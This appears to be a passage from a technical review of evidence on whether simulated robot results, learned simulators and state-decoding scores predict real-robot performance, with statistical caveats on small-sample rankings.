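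With only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.75 in a single setting has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. When Dong and colleagues trained five encoders to predict the state while learning the task, success rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is some further evidence that encoding the state causes better performance. Decoding scores from simulation also correlated strongly with success on a real arm, though this check covered only five encoders and two tasks. Most of these results concern ordinary task performance, so they are weaker evidence about robustness than the results of Träuble and colleagues.

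A proxy measure can mislead if it covers the wrong situations. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tests networks that predict how a four-legged robot will move, so that policies can train inside the predictions. One new network predicted held-out recordings more accurately than the original at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet a policy that never fell in the original network's simulation fell in 39% of episodes in the new one's. The recordings didn't cover the situations that a policy enters when it strays from normal walking. PASTA's prediction errors could mislead in the same way, because a robot with a dead sensor soon enters states that its recordings don't cover.

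### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

For robot arms, results in simulation often predict results on real hardware. *REALM* (2025) compares nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real attempts by three policies on seven tasks, under five kinds of disturbance. The simulated and real results correlated strongly, overall and for individual disturbances, and the policies' rankings were largely the same. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), three policies kept the same ranking in all four settings tested, with a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. The simulation predicted which policy was safer, but not how often each would act unsafely.

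Some of the perfect matches between simulated and real rankings are based on very few policies. *RoboLab* (2026) finds the same order in simulation and reality for four policies, which would happen by chance one time in 24. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) finds the same order for five policies, all of which scored higher in simulation. But the best two succeeded in 29 and 24 of 45 real attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, so another round of real attempts might reverse their order.

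*RoboDojo* (2026) provides a counterexample, since several policies ranked differently in simulation and in reality. The researchers point to motor delays, calibration errors and unstable contact, which a simulator may not reproduce. A policy that depends on precise timing could do well in simulation but lose its advantage on a real arm.

The evidence on walking, which is closer to PASTA's subject, is less encouraging. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) compared policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid from late in training, when the reward had levelled off. Neither the reward in the simulator nor tests with randomised or deliberately difficult conditions reliably predicted which policy would do better on the real robot, with or without disturbances. These policies probably differ less than policies built by different methods, so they are harder to rank. Khor and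 Weng also propose their own ranking method, based on the worst expected reward under conditions close to those in the simulator, so independent replication would be valuable.

Most of the comparisons with robot arms change the scene, the objects or their positions, so they don't show whether rankings hold when a sensor fails or gravity changes. Changing gravity for a real robot is impractical, but its software could easily replace one joint reading with zero. Researchers could repeat PASTA's sensor test at little risk on a slow-moving arm or a walking robot in a safety harness.
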